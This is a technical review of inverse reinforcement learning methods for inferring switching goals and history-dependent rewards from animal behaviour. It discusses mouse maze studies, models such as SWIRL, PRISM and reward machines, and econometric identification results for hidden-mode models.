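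### How gradual needs can produce sudden switches

Goals can change in steps even if the needs behind them change smoothly. Suppose a mouse is equally far from the port and the exit, and its discounted rewards for reaching them are 6 and 4. With σ = 1, the soft-optimal rule makes it head for the port 88% of the time. If the rewards drift to 4 and 6, this falls to 12%. This modest change in reward almost reverses the mouse's behaviour, so an observer could easily mistake the drift for a sudden switch between two fixed reward functions.

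*Neural landscape diffusion resolves conflicts between needs across time* (2023) combines steps and drift in another way. In its experiment, hungry and thirsty mice chose freely between food and water at equal distances. They chose one for a while and then switched at unpredictable times, rather than alternating or mixing their choices evenly. Recordings from many brain areas showed a persistent internal goal state that predicted the mouse's future choices.

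The researchers modelled this state as a point that moves randomly over a landscape with valleys for different goals. The point usually stays in one valley, but random movement occasionally carries it over the ridge into another. The landscape shifts as the mouse eats and drinks. Simulations matched the mice's behaviour, their brain activity before a switch, and the effects of using light to stimulate thirst.

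In the simplest models of this kind, the rate of crossing rises exponentially as the ridge gets lower. If the ridge drops by one unit of noise, crossings become about 2.7 times as frequent, and a bout that would have lasted 50 choices lasts about 18. A need can therefore change gradually while the goal switches abruptly, and the probability of a switch changes with the need. If this account is right, a hidden Markov model with constant transition probabilities correctly treats goals as discrete but leaves out the gradual change in how long they last.

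This is stronger evidence than the maze comparisons because the experiment measures something besides choice and changes the need directly by stimulating thirst. But an experiment that offers only food and water will tend to produce choices that look like two goals. Exploration, which dominates in the maze, has no equally obvious place in the landscape.

Other physiological studies mostly concern strategies or willingness to work. As *Identifying the factors governing internal state switches* notes, earlier research found that mice rely on different neural circuits in different hidden states. *Decision-making dynamics are predicted by arousal and uninstructed movements* examined mice in hearing and vision tasks designed to produce states from drowsiness to high arousal. The mice switched among several performance states, and their arousal and spontaneous movements predicted this switching.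 Because arousal varies continuously, the performance states could be discrete states triggered by arousal or just convenient divisions of a continuous range.

*Dorsal raphe nucleus controls motivation-state transitions in monkeys* (2025) provides evidence more closely related to reward. The monkeys chose whether to pursue or reject opportunities of different value, and a hidden Markov model divided their choices into motivation states. The study concludes that the dorsal raphe nucleus, a cluster of cells in the brainstem, controls the transitions between these states. A change in motivation can alter how much a monkey wants every reward without changing which one it prefers, so even a sharp transition does not necessarily mean that the monkey's goal has changed.

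## Telling a reward switch from memory or a missing state variable

A mouse that drinks and then walks away from the water port may have stopped wanting water, or it may want water as much as before but remember that the port is empty. An unchanging reward can therefore look like a switch if the mouse remembers more than the model allows, or if the analyst has left a variable out of the state.

### One corridor, three accounts

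Consider a corridor with the mouse's home at one end, a water port at the other and one place in between. The port releases one drop per visit and resets only after the mouse has been home. From either end the mouse has to go back to the middle, where it picks an end. Suppose it picks the end it did not just come from with probability 0.9. As with the round trips in the maze, a single reward that depends only on location and action cannot produce this. At least three other accounts can:

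| Account | What earns a reward | What changes |
|---|---|---|
| Two rewards | In water mode, reaching the port; in home mode, reaching home | The mode, on reaching the end that the current mode rewards |
| One reward, with thirst in the state | Reaching the port thirsty, or reaching home after a drink | Thirst, which a drink ends and which returns at home |
| One reward over recent history | Reaching an end, if the mouse was at the other end two steps earlier | Only the list of places visited |

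Let every reward in the table be log 9, or about 2.20, with σ = 1. The mouse is back in the middle two steps after choosing either end, with equally good prospects, so the two actions differ only in their immediate reward. The log-odds of picking the rewarded end are therefore log 9 in all three accounts, which gives a probability of 0.9.

The accounts coincide because they share an equation. Let u be a label that past events determine, and let δ(u,s′) be its new value when the mouse enters s′. Then

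Q(s,u,a) = r(s,u,a) + γ Σ_s′ P(s′|s,a) V(s′, δ(u,s′))

If u is a reward mode, this is the Bellman equation with anticipation. If u is thirst, it is the ordinary Bellman equation with one more state variable. If u summarises where the mouse has been, it is the Bellman equation for a history-dependent reward.

Modes that change at random do not fit this pattern exactly, because past events no longer determine u. But the switching model still gives every action a probability that depends only on the record so far:

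P(a_t|past) = Σ_k P(z_t = k|past) π_k(a_t|s_t)

A mouse with a single reward function and a perfect memory could follow the same policy as a mouse whose reward function switches. If we treat each possible history as a separate state, Cao and colleagues' theorem guarantees that some reward function over histories produces that policy. That function may need a different value for every history, whereas the switching model needs only K reward functions and a table of transition probabilities. In that case the switching model is simpler, but both fit the behaviour equally well.

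A switching model can also produce convincing hidden states when the demonstrator's reward never switches. Kumar and Pitkow (2019), in *Belief dynamics extraction*, fitted a model with switching hidden states to a simulated optimal forager, and the states corresponded to the agent's changing beliefs. An analyst who saw only the agent's movements could easily have mistaken these states for goals.

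### Experiments that would separate the accounts

More undisturbed trips along the corridor would not help. Murjani and Patel (2026), in *Exact Distinguishability in Non-Markovian Decision Processes*, proved that if two models assign the same probability to every history a data-collection method can produce, no amount of data from that method changes the odds between them. Their example is a freight planner who avoids a route for one period after every late delivery. The records cannot show whether lateness carries over to the next period, because the planner never uses the route in that period. Sending one shipment straight after a late delivery would begin to test this.

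Murjani and Patel's theorem is about models of an environment, but it also applies to the corridor if the experimenter's interventions take the place of the planner's actions and the mouse's choices take the place of the environment's responses. These interventions would move the odds:

| Intervention | Two rewards | Thirst in the state | Last two steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give the mouse a drink in the middle, on its way to the port | Port, 90% | Home, 90% | Port, 90% |
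| Let it reach the port but withhold the drop | Home, 90% | Port, 90% | Home, 90% |
| After a drink, shut it in the middle for an hour | Home, 90% | Port, if thirst returns with time | No preference |

When a mouse carries on to the port just after drinking in the middle, the odds of the two-reward explanation over the thirst explanation rise by a factor of nine. Two such trips raise them by a factor of 81.

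None of these tests shows whether the mouse leaves because it wants to go home or because it knows the port is empty. To find out, the experimenter could make the port refill immediately and give the mouse time to learn this. If the mouse had been leaving because it expected no more water, it should now stay for a second drop. If it wanted to go home, it should still leave.

The interventions test particular rules for switching. If drinking switches the mode wherever it happens, "water mode" is equivalent to thirst, so the two-reward account and the thirst account make the same predictions.

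### Modes with a short memory

*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Switching Rewards and History Dependency* presents SWIRL, a method that combines hidden modes with memory. The probability of the next mode depends on the current mode and the animal's location, as in Nguyen and colleagues' model. The reward and the policy in each mode depend on the last L locations. With L = 1, they depend only on the current location, and with L = 2, they also depend on the previous one.

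SWIRL handles the memory by treating each sequence of L locations as a single state. With L = 2, the 127-node maze has 252 possible ordered pairs, because a mouse can only arrive from a neighbouring node. Sheng and colleagues object that the number of sequences grows as the number of states to the power L, but that formula gives 16,129 pairs because it includes nodes that aren't neighbours. Longer memories still take more computation. Fitting took 15–30 minutes with L = 2 and two to three hours with L = 4, on different graphics cards.

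SWIRL is closely related to a standard tool of animal research, the autoregressive hidden Markov model. In that model, each hidden mode has its own rule for predicting the next observation from the previous ones. A reward mode supplies such a rule once we average over actions:

P(s_{t+1}|s_t,z_t) = Σ_a P(s_{t+1}|s_t,a) π_{z_t}(a|s_t)

With a memory of L locations, the prediction uses the last L observations. SWIRL derives π from a reward, whereas the autoregressive model estimates the prediction rule directly.

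In a simulated test on a 5×5 grid, the demonstrator alternated between a home reward and a water reward. The water reward was given for entering the port and for leaving it. The demonstrator was more likely to switch to the home reward after visiting the port, and to the water reward after visiting home. The researchers generated 200 trajectories of 500 steps each and fitted the models to 80% of them.

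Only the full version, with location-dependent switching and L = 2, recovered the rewards accurately. The two versions with location-dependent switching identified the segments reliably, while the two without it were less accurate and less consistent. Both results are expected because the demonstrator followed the full version's rules. All four versions predicted better than a single-reward model, which the researchers take as a sign of more than one mode. But the single-reward model had no memory, so the comparison doesn't show whether the improvement came from modes or memory.

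### Longer histories in the labyrinth

For the mouse maze, the researchers split the records of the ten water-deprived mice into 238 trajectories of 500 steps each. With three modes, SWIRL recovered a water map, a home map and an explore map without being given the locations of the port or the entrance. Both location-dependent switching and a two-step memory improved predictions on held-out trajectories.

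The full model's segments were also easier to interpret. Port visits came near the end of its water segments. The simpler versions switched rapidly and produced water segments in which the mouse never reached the port. This supports the full model, although the researchers judged the segments by events they already considered important.

Extending the history to three and four locations improved prediction further and gave nearly the same segments and similar reward maps. The segments therefore do not depend much on memory length, but the mouse's choices depend on more of the past than the main model includes. Adding a fourth mode mostly split exploration into two similar maps.

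The time since the last drink is probably a relevant variable. The port's 90-second delay lasts about 50 choices, far more than a memory of four locations can cover. In explore mode, SWIRL inferred a reward of 1.0 for leaving the port and 0.4 for staying, which the researchers attribute to the delay. If they are right, part of the inferred "reward" reflects the mouse's knowledge of how the port works. An analyst could add the time since the last drink to the state and fit a single reward, but the study did not include that model or any other one-mode model with memory.

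### Spontaneous behaviour and dopamine

The researchers also applied SWIRL to mice wandering in an empty arena with no food or water. An existing program had divided video of the mice into short behaviours such as walking, sniffing and grooming. They kept the nine most common, merged consecutive repeats and used 159 trajectories of 300 behaviours each. They treated the current behaviour as the state and the choice of the next behaviour as the action.

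Here, adding history to the reward made predictions worse, while letting the switching probabilities depend on the current behaviour improved them. The researchers suggest that merging repeats obscured the timing, since one entry may last much longer than another. The worse predictions are weak evidence for their conclusion that the behaviour depends only on the current state, because a model with a two-step memory has roughly nine times as many rewards to estimate and could have overfitted even if the mice used their memory.

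All four versions of SWIRL predicted better than autoregressive models. This advantage more likely comes from how the researchers fitted the models than from learning rewards, which is the researchers' explanation. SWIRL's rewards here are so flexible that SWIRL and an autoregressive model with the same switching rule can represent the same behaviour.

Dopamine measurements provided a check on the inferred reward maps using data other than behaviour. The five maps' correlations with average dopamine levels in part of the striatum, a region deep in the brain, were 0.40, 0.04, 0.18, 0.48 and 0.27. Two maps therefore correlate moderately with dopamine, and one correlates almost not at all. Even the stronger correlations should be interpreted cautiously, because many different reward maps produce the same policy, and their correlations with dopamine can differ.

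### A recurrent network in place of transition probabilities

Sheng and colleagues avoid choosing a memory length. In their Probabilistic Recurrent Intention Switching Model, or PRISM, a recurrent neural network keeps a running summary of the trajectory. At each step it outputs a probability f_t(k) for every mode k, and the algorithm combines this with the mode's policy:

w_t(k) ∝ f_t(k) π_k(a_t|s_t)

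These mode posteriors then weight the reward updates and serve as targets for training the network. The model has no transition probabilities between modes, so persistence has to come from the network's summary or from penalties for rapid changes. The researchers used those penalties only in the maze.

The first test of PRISM used a simulated demonstrator that becomes frustrated. It heads for a goal on a 5×5 grid, and a hidden counter c goes up by one each time it meets a barrier. It then switches between pursuing and abandoning the goal with probability 0.15c, up to a maximum of 0.9, and resets the counter after a switch. Until it switches, the probability is 0.15 at the first barrier, 0.30 at the second and 0.45 at the third. A Markov chain with fixed transition probabilities cannot reproduce this increase. An analyst could equally call the counter a missing state variable.

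PRISM had the highest held-out log-likelihood. The paper also reports that it came closest to the true values under both goals, but its own table disagrees:

| Method | Error when pursuing the goal | Error when abandoning it |
|---|---|---|
| PRISM, two modes | 2.40 | 5.60 |
| Hierarchical inverse Q-learning, two modes | 2.51 | 6.12 |
| Inverse action-value iteration, one reward | 2.06 | 6.74 |

The single reward was closer than PRISM for pursuing the goal, both on this measure and on one that considers only the starting state. The difference is about as large as PRISM's variation between test sets, so the two may be equally good for that behaviour. A second mode helped only when the demonstrator gave up.

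### The action on both sides of the comparison

On the same 238 maze trajectories, PRISM with three modes had a log-likelihood of −0.65 per step, compared with −0.73 for SWIRL with L = 2. These scores correspond to average probabilities of 52% and 48% for the mouse's actual choice.

The comparison is unequal, however, because PRISM's network takes as input the action it helps predict, while SWIRL's forward pass computes each step's mode probabilities from earlier steps only.

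As an extreme example, suppose a mouse turns left or right at random, and a model has one mode that goes left with probability 0.9 and another that goes right with probability 0.9. A network that takes the turn as input can select the left mode for every left turn and the right mode for every right turn. It then assigns 0.9 to whichever turn occurred, so its values for left and right add up to 1.8 and are not valid probabilities. Its score is log 0.9, or −0.11 per turn, whereas a prediction made without seeing the turn can average at most log 0.5, or −0.69.

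It is unclear how much of PRISM's lead comes from this. Access to the action doesn't guarantee a high score, since a version with a Transformer in place of the recurrent network scored −0.87 in the maze, no better than a single mode. Sheng and colleagues also mention a variant whose mode probabilities depend on the previous mode and the previous observation. It reached a comparable log-likelihood but gave less interpretable rewards. That variant could provide a fair comparison, but they give no figures for it. Another solution would be to feed the network the previous action instead of the current one.

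The same problem affects the results on BridgeData V2, a collection of recordings of remotely controlled robot arms. Sheng and colleagues passed each camera image through a pretrained vision network, grouped the outputs into 2,048 states and grouped the arm's movements into 32 actions. With four modes, PRISM scored −1.17 and divided the recordings into approaching or departing, grasping, carrying and idling.

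The segments had clear boundaries and looked similar across objects and settings. But a network that takes the current action as input can recognise grasping from the gripper closing, without inferring a goal. A missing variable could also explain the difference between approaching and carrying. If the 2,048 states do not reliably show whether the gripper is holding something, one reward for moving an object to its destination will look like two.

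### Reward machines

A reward machine makes memory part of a single reward. *RM-VLM* (2026) defines it as a small number of nodes, with events in the environment that move the machine between nodes and produce rewards. The current state and node are then enough to determine a reward that depends on the past. The corridor needs only two nodes, "drop available" and "drop taken". Reaching the port moves the machine from the first to the second, and reaching home moves it back.

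Each node has its own best policy, so nodes can look much like reward modes. In an example from *Learning Reward Machines* (2021), an agent first presses a button, then looks for a cookie in a blue room, and may eat it in a green one. The machine has a different policy for each stage, so a switching model could label the stages as three goals, although the agent is seeking a cookie throughout.

Early methods for learning reward machines usually required the analyst to observe the rewards. *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Non-Markovian Rewards* (2024) uses a randomised search to infer a machine from behaviour alone, and tests this on grid worlds. *Active Reward Machine Inference From Raw State Trajectories* (Shehab, Aspeel and Ozay, 2026) also infers which places count as the same kind of event, so the analyst doesn't have to mark the port or home in advance.

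The method looks for two paths that end in the same place but lead to different action probabilities there, which means the machine must be in a different node after each path. For example, a mouse in the middle of the corridor goes to the port with probability 0.9 if it came from home and 0.1 if it came from the port, so one node is not enough. The algorithm turns every such pair of paths into a constraint, and a general-purpose solver searches for machines that satisfy all the constraints. Ordinary inverse reinforcement learning can then find the rewards in a separate step.

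With n states and at most m nodes, paths longer than nm² steps add no further constraints. For the mouse maze with m = 2, this limit is 508 steps. Because the number of possible paths grows exponentially with their length, the algorithm starts with short paths and then queries longer ones that split the remaining candidate machines most evenly.

Shehab, Aspeel and Ozay tested this on a robot in a 4×4 grid that patrols four rooms in order:

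| | All paths | Selected paths |
|---|---|---|
| Longest path | 9 steps | 13 steps |
| Pairs used as constraints | 414 million | 0.29 million |
| Memory for the pairs | 24.8 GB | 0.15 GB |
| Average running time | 7,186 seconds | 3,545 seconds |

Searching all paths, with the solver using a sample of the 414 million pairs, recovered the true machine and the grouping of cells into rooms, except for their names. Selecting paths gave the same answer in 96.6% of 30 trials when the algorithm compared 200 candidates at a time. In a second task, where the robot picked up and delivered items while avoiding a danger zone, selection succeeded in all 15 trials with 100 candidates. Choosing paths at random still had not narrowed the candidates down after paths of 20 steps.

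These results show that behaviour can reveal a hidden memory, but the algorithm needs the exact action probabilities after each path. With real data, two estimates of the same probability will almost always differ by chance, and the algorithm would wrongly count each difference as evidence for another node. A tolerance like the one Murjani and Patel use would help if the estimation error is less than a quarter of the smallest real difference. In the corridor, that difference is 0.8, so the error must be below 0.2, which about 20 visits after each path would usually achieve. In the maze, however, most long paths occur once or never.

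Behaviour also cannot reveal a node that doesn't affect it. In *Learning Reward Machines from Partially Observed Optimal Policies*, Shehab, Aspeel and Ozay (2025) give the example of a robot that earns a lasting reward for stacking blocks correctly, but earns nothing from then on if it passes through a forbidden arrangement. In both cases it then moves at random, so its later behaviour doesn't show whether it succeeded. More than 1,000 machines with up to four nodes fitted the behaviour, but when limited to three nodes, the algorithm found only one, ignoring differences in node names, and it was smaller than the true machine. The journal version, *Learning Reward Machines from Partially Observed Policies*, adds data from mice and a simulated test on a robot arm with continuous states.

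These machines move between nodes only in response to recorded events. If a mouse loses interest in water at a random moment, nothing in its path marks the change, and averaging over its visits hides it. A hidden mode can represent that change, so the analyst can test for it.

### Choosing among the accounts

The following procedure starts with analyses of existing data and turns to new experiments only when those cannot decide.

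1. Add recorded variables that could matter to the state, such as the time since the last drink and whether the port is ready. Then fit a single reward. For the labyrinth, this requires no new measurements.

2. Fit models with one mode and increasingly long histories alongside models with several modes. Give them all the same form of reward and the same method of solving for it. If one mode with memory predicts as well as several modes, the behaviour gives no reason to prefer a switching reward.

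3. Score every model on whole held-out sessions, using only earlier actions to set the mode probabilities. To check for leaks, add up the predicted probabilities of all possible actions at each step, computing each one as if that action had occurred. They should add up to 1.

4. If several modes still predict better, look at when they change. Switches that reliably follow a recorded event, such as a drink, suggest that a reward machine will do equally well. If runs of similar choices remain after the model accounts for a long history, something unrecorded is probably persisting. It could be a want, but it could also be thirst or a belief.

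5. For each pair of accounts that remains, find the shortest feasible intervention after which they predict different choices. When past events determine the hidden label, Murjani and Patel's algorithm can do this. It starts both models together, follows every combination of hidden labels they can reach, and stops at the first one where their predictions differ. It agreed with an exhaustive check on all 3,700 pairs of models they tried.

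6. Write down each account's prediction before running the experiment, and do not refit the switching rule afterwards. A flexible enough rule can absorb almost any result. If a mouse turns back after a drink in the middle of the corridor, an analyst could simply add a switch there, and the account with two rewards would survive a test it had failed.

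## What the data can and cannot determine

An analyst fitting a switching model wants to know how many modes there are, how the demonstrator switches between them, what policy each mode follows and what reward explains each policy. Enough data can usually determine the transitions and the policies, and can at least set a lower bound on the number of modes. The rewards remain partly undetermined however much behaviour the analyst records, even when everything else is known.

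Econometricians call a quantity "identified" if only one value of it is consistent with the probability distribution over possible records. This definition assumes unlimited data, so a quantity can be identified even if no real dataset is large enough to estimate it accurately.

### Three choices as measurements of one mode

Suppose the demonstrator at the fork chooses three times. As before, it goes left with probability 0.9 in the left-leaning mode and 0.2 in the right-leaning mode. The modes start out equally likely, and each persists with probability 0.9. The analyst knows none of these numbers, only how often each sequence of three choices occurs.

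Given the mode at the second choice, the three choices are independent, because only the mode connects them. The first and third choices therefore also measure that mode, but less precisely, because the mode may change between choices. If the demonstrator is left-leaning at the second choice, its first choice was left with probability 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.83. If it is right-leaning, this probability is 0.27. The same probabilities apply to the third choice.

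| First and third choices | All records | Records with a left turn in the middle |
|---|---|---|
| Left, left | 0.381 | 0.317 |
| Left, right | 0.169 | 0.083 |
| Right, left | 0.169 | 0.083 |
| Right, right | 0.281 | 0.066 |

Each column is the sum of a part from the left-leaning mode and a part from the right-leaning mode. Requiring a left turn in the middle multiplies the left-leaning part by 0.9 and the right-leaning part by 0.2. Subtracting 0.9 times the first column from the second therefore cancels the left-leaning part and leaves only the right-leaning part. Within one mode the outer choices are independent, so in the result the product of the top and bottom entries equals the product of the two middle entries.

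The analyst doesn't know the 0.9, but can look for every multiple x that has this effect:

(0.317 − 0.381x)(0.066 − 0.281x) = (0.083 − 0.169x)²

With unrounded figures this simplifies to x² − 1.1x + 0.18 = 0, whose solutions, 0.9 and 0.2, are the two modes' probabilities of going left. The entries left over after each subtraction give the 0.27 and the 0.83. Solving 0.83 = 0.9p + 0.2(1 − p) then gives a persistence of p = 0.9. If every demonstrator had a fixed type, the leftover entries would give 0.2 and 0.9, so the same three choices also distinguish switching from fixed types.

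The method fails if both modes have the same policy, or if the next mode doesn't depend on the present one, in which case the first and third choices contain no information about the second. Close to these cases, the method works in principle but needs too many records to be practical. Lowering the probability of staying in the same mode from 0.9 to 0.6 reduces the covariance between the first and third choices from 0.078 to 0.0049. This is about one sixteenth as large, so detecting it takes about 256 times as many records.

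With K modes, the observations on each side need at least K possible outcomes, and no mode's outcome probabilities can be a weighted combination of the other modes'. An analyst who sees only left and right turns can use longer stretches of behaviour, since two consecutive turns on each side have four possible outcomes.

### Panel length and variation for fixed types

Economists worked out the case of fixed types first. *Nonparametric Identification and Estimation of Finite Mixture Models of Dynamic Discrete Choices* (Kasahara and Shimotsu, 2006) starts from Hall and Zhou's count of equations and unknowns. For two types whose choice probabilities may change over time, two yes-or-no choices give 3 equations in 5 unknowns, while three choices give 7 equations in 7 unknowns.

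Kasahara and Shimotsu add observed states, such as a worker's wage or a mouse's location. A person of type m chooses action a in state s with probability π_m(a|s), and a share ρ_m of people has type m. If the state transitions are the same for every type, we can divide them out, and the probability of a record becomes

Σ_m ρ_m p_m(s_1,a_1) Π_{t≥2} π_m(a_t|s_t)

where p_m is the type's probability of starting with that state and action. Every sequence of states gives a new equation with the same unknowns. With M types and two actions, three periods are enough if there are M − 1 states ξ_1, …, ξ_{M−1} for which the matrix with rows

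(1, π_m(left|ξ_1), …, π_m(left|ξ_{M−1}))

is invertible. There must also be a starting combination of state and action whose probability differs between all the types. If there isn't, the method needs a fourth period.

Suppose there are three types of mouse and two forks. The first type goes left with probability 0.9 at the first fork and 0.1 at the second, the second type with probability 0.5 at both, and the third type with probability 0.1 at the first and 0.9 at the second. The matrix is not invertible because the second type is the average of the other two. With five periods, the analyst can solve this by also using the probability of going left twice at the same fork. At the first fork, this probability is 0.81 for the first type, 0.25 for the second and 0.01 for the third, so the second type is no longer the average of the other two. If the state never varies, the analyst needs 2M −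 1 periods for M types.

These results assume that a person can get from any state to any other in one period, which is false in a maze. They also assume that the previous choice affects the current one only through the state. When Kasahara and Shimotsu drop this second assumption and let state transitions differ between types, they need six periods. They use only records in which the first, third and fifth periods have the same state and action, which makes the second, fourth and sixth independent for a given type.

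Higgins and Jochmans (2023), in *Identification Of Mixtures Of Dynamic Discrete Choices*, found a gap in this argument. It produces a separate list of types, in arbitrary order, for each value at which the analyst fixes the odd periods. If the lists give left-turn probabilities of 0.9 and 0.2 at one fork, and 0.7 and 0.4 at another, the analyst cannot tell whether the type with 0.9 at the first fork has 0.7 or 0.4 at the second.

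Higgins and Jochmans match the lists by following the types along paths between states, and they need only four periods. For every middle state, the table of what comes before and after must have a rank equal to the number of types. The types must also differ in how likely they are to take some path that returns to its starting point. In one example with three states, both types stay in the third state with probability 0.2, but they meet this condition because only one type ever goes from there to the first state and back. At least one state must also connect to every other state for all types.

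Kasahara and Shimotsu's method can handle up to two types with four periods of data, four types with six periods and eight types with eight, if each period's observation can take only two values. Recording more in each period raises these limits, so an experimenter could gain as much from measuring a mouse's speed as from watching it for longer. *Dynamic Discrete-Continuous Choice Models* (Bruneel-Zupanc, 2025) extends their proof to records that combine a discrete choice, such as whether to work, with a continuous one, such as how much to spend. The extended proof requires more than six observations per person.

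### A hidden state that changes between choices

Hu and Shum (2012), in *Nonparametric identification of dynamic models with unobserved state variables*, let the hidden state change over time and depend on earlier choices. They need four consecutive periods of data if the rules of the process stay the same, and five if they change. Earlier and later observations again serve as measurements of the hidden state. Neighbouring observations may now affect each other directly, so Hu and Shum hold the two middle periods at chosen values and compare the outer ones.

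Write w_t for everything observed in period t and z_t for the hidden state. The 2008 draft by Hu and Shum sets out four conditions:

- The next observation and hidden state depend only on the current ones, and the previous hidden state does not affect w_t directly: f(w_t|w_{t−1}, z_t, z_{t−1}) = f(w_t|w_{t−1}, z_t).
- The outer observations contain enough information to tell the hidden states apart, which in the discrete case means that certain tables are invertible.
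- For some pair of current values w and w′ and some pair of previous values u and u′, the ratio f(w|u,z) f(w′|u′,z) / [f(w′|u,z) f(w|u′,z)] differs between hidden states.
- Some known feature of the next observation, such as its average, rises steadily with the hidden state. This puts the hidden states in order.

The third condition is a problem for switching rewards because a reward mode normally affects only choices. The ratio measures how strongly the previous observation affects the current one, and Bunting points out that it is the same for every type if types differ only in their choices. Slides by Hu and Shum show the same problem with bus engines. The conditions fail if an engine's hidden state affects only its running cost, but they can hold if it affects how far the bus is driven.

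The data can still be informative when these conditions fail. At the fork, the ratio equals 1 in both modes, yet three choices were enough to recover everything.

A more recent theorem fits switching rewards better. Higgins and Jochmans (2025), in *Learning Markov Processes with Latent Variables*, consider two variables that together form a Markov chain with constant transition probabilities, when the analyst sees only one of the variables. Under certain conditions, four consecutive observations determine those probabilities and the starting distribution, apart from the names of the hidden states. Location and mode form such a chain in Nguyen and colleagues' model.

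In the labyrinth, we would still need longer stretches of behaviour to infer the mouse's mode. A mouse at a dead end must have come from the neighbouring fork and must return to it, so we can't infer its mode from just the steps before and after.

Hu and Shum's simulation illustrates how much precision an estimate can lose when the hidden state is unobserved. They generated 50,000 records with two hidden states and two possible observations, then estimated the transition probabilities by following the steps of their proof. One probability of about 0.15 had a standard error of 0.135, compared with 0.0075 when they used the hidden state as data. Maximum likelihood uses the data more efficiently, and Higgins and Jochmans prefer it for that reason, but it can't supply information that the records lack.

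### A free function for every mode

Suppose the data have settled all the policies, and the demonstrator does not anticipate its switches. Cao and colleagues' theorem then lists every reward that fits mode k:

r_k(s,a) = σ log π_k(a|s) + v_k(s) − γ Σ_s′ P(s′|s,a) v_k(s′)

Each mode has its own free values v_k(s), so three modes in the 127-node maze leave 381 free numbers.

For example, suppose a mouse at home can rest or walk, and we ignore what happens later. It rests 20% of the time in water mode and 80% of the time in tired mode. If resting is worth 0 in both modes, walking is worth 1.39 in water mode and −1.39 in tired mode, so tiredness makes walking unpleasant. If walking is worth 0 instead, resting is worth −1.39 in water mode and 1.39 in tired mode, so tiredness makes resting pleasant. Both sets of rewards produce the same behaviour, and adding 10 to every reward in one mode doesn't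 change it either, so the behaviour can't show whether the mouse is better off thirsty or tired.

The scale of the reward is also uncertain, because choices determine only the ratio of a value difference to the noise σ. Suppose a mouse takes a corridor 90% of the time in one mode and 68% in another. It could have the same reward in both modes but choose with three times as much noise in the second. An analyst can infer two rewards from the two policies only by assuming that noise and discounting are the same in both modes. This is a strong assumption for the engaged and disengaged states in perceptual tasks, which differ most obviously in attention.

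Rewards that may change at every step are even more ambiguous. *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning*, by Shehab, Tercan and Ozay, uses a version of the formula with a new free function at each step, which means 63,500 free numbers for 500 steps in the maze. In their setting the task ends at a known time, so a policy can change as the end approaches even if the reward does not. Their algorithm finds the smallest number of switches that fits the policy, which is only a lower bound on how many times the demonstrator's reward changed.

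If the demonstrator does anticipate its switches, we apply the theorem to combinations of state and mode:

r_z(s,a) = σ log π_z(a|s) + v(s,z) − γ Σ_s′ P(s′|s,a) Σ_z′ P(z′|z,s′) v(s′,z′)

Each state still has one free value in each mode. But changing a value in tired mode now also changes the rewards in water mode, because a thirsty mouse takes into account that it may soon be tired.

### What further assumptions add

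Economists usually remove the ambiguity by assumption. Bunting, for example, treats the discount factor as known and sets the reward for one action to zero in every state. If we call this action 0 and apply the same assumption to every mode, then

v_k(s) = −σ log π_k(0|s) + γ Σ_s′ P(s′|s,0) v_k(s′)

which has exactly one solution, and the rewards follow from it. They now look comparable across modes, but only because the analyst has assumed that action 0 is worth the same in all of them. If action 0 is resting, that is hard to believe of a tired mouse. Bunting warns that such assumptions are not innocuous, citing work by Andriy Norets and Xun Tang in which the choice of the zero-reward action can affect predictions about new policies.

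Changing the surroundings provides real information. Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, consider two demonstrators with the same reward but different transition probabilities or discount factors. The formula must give the same reward for both. With superscripts for the two settings, this means

[v¹(s) − γ¹ Σ_s′ P¹(s′|s,a) v¹(s′)] − [v²(s) − γ² Σ_s′ P²(s′|s,a) v²(s′)] = σ log π²(a|s) − σ log π¹(a|s)

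for every state and action. With 127 places and four actions, these are 508 linear equations in 254 unknowns. Rolland and colleagues proved that the data determine the reward up to one added constant exactly when the system's rank is one less than the number of unknowns, here 253. An analyst can check this before running the experiment, provided the transition probabilities are known.

One mouse can provide both sets of behaviour if the experimenter opens a shortcut halfway through the night. Moving the water port would not work, because that changes the reward for being at a particular place. The analyst also has to match the modes before the change to those after it. Even if this succeeds, when the mouse doesn't foresee its switches, the reward function in each mode still has its own unknown constant, so reward levels can't be compared across modes.

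Rolland and colleagues also proved that the reward cannot be identified from any number of demonstrators if part of the state changes independently of actions and of the rest of the state. They have variables such as the weather in mind, but the result also applies to a reward mode with constant transition probabilities. The mouse gets any bonus for being in tired mode whatever it does, so the bonus never affects its choices. Even if the mouse anticipates mode changes, its behaviour can contain information about the relative reward levels of the modes only if it has some control over its mode, for example because drinking ends thirst.

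Observing behaviour under two known discount factors can replace observing it in two environments, if the available actions lead to sufficiently different states. It is difficult to observe a single demonstrator under two discount factors. If the actions meet the same condition and the reward is known to depend only on the state, one demonstrator is enough.

Building the reward from a few known features also helps. If no combination of the features has the same value everywhere, this can remove even the uncertainty about an added constant. For example, an analyst who is sure that only the port and the exit carry rewards can't add 10 to the reward at every place, so the reward levels in the two modes become comparable, as long as σ is the same in both.

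### Choosing the number of modes

In theory, we can find the number of modes from the rank of a table. If the rows list what happened before a given moment and the columns list what happened after it, the rank can't exceed the number of modes, and equals it if the modes are sufficiently distinct. At the fork, a table of two past choices against two future ones has four rows but a rank of only two. With real data, sampling noise almost always gives the table full rank, so the analyst must decide which small deviations to ignore.

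A low rank doesn't rule out further modes either. A table with one past choice and one future choice has only two rows, so it cannot reveal a third mode. Bunting notes that the data in general determine only a lower bound on the number of types.

Information criteria replace this judgement with a penalty, but its size depends on how the analyst describes a mode. With 14,000 steps, the Bayesian information criterion subtracts about 4.8 units of log-likelihood per parameter. Excluding transition probabilities, the penalty is about 33 units for a mode with seven reward weights and about 2,400 for a mode with 508 free rewards. However, 127 of those 508 are the free values from the formula above, which cannot affect the likelihood. Counting only the other 381 would lower the penalty to about 1,800 and could change how many modes the criterion selects.

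Comparing models by held-out likelihood avoids counting parameters, but the likelihood can keep rising as modes are added, as it did with the robot recordings. The extra modes may be correcting for a wrong assumption about how long a mode lasts. Suppose a mouse's runs to the port always last exactly six steps. A single mode that lasts six steps on average gives such a run a probability of (5/6)^5 × 1/6, or 0.067. Six modes with identical policies, each lasting one step and leading to the next, give it a probability of 1. New runs also last six steps, so the six-mode model has the higher held-out likelihood, although the mouse wants the same thing throughout. Chen's bounds for misspecified dynamics address a related error but don't correct the number of modes.

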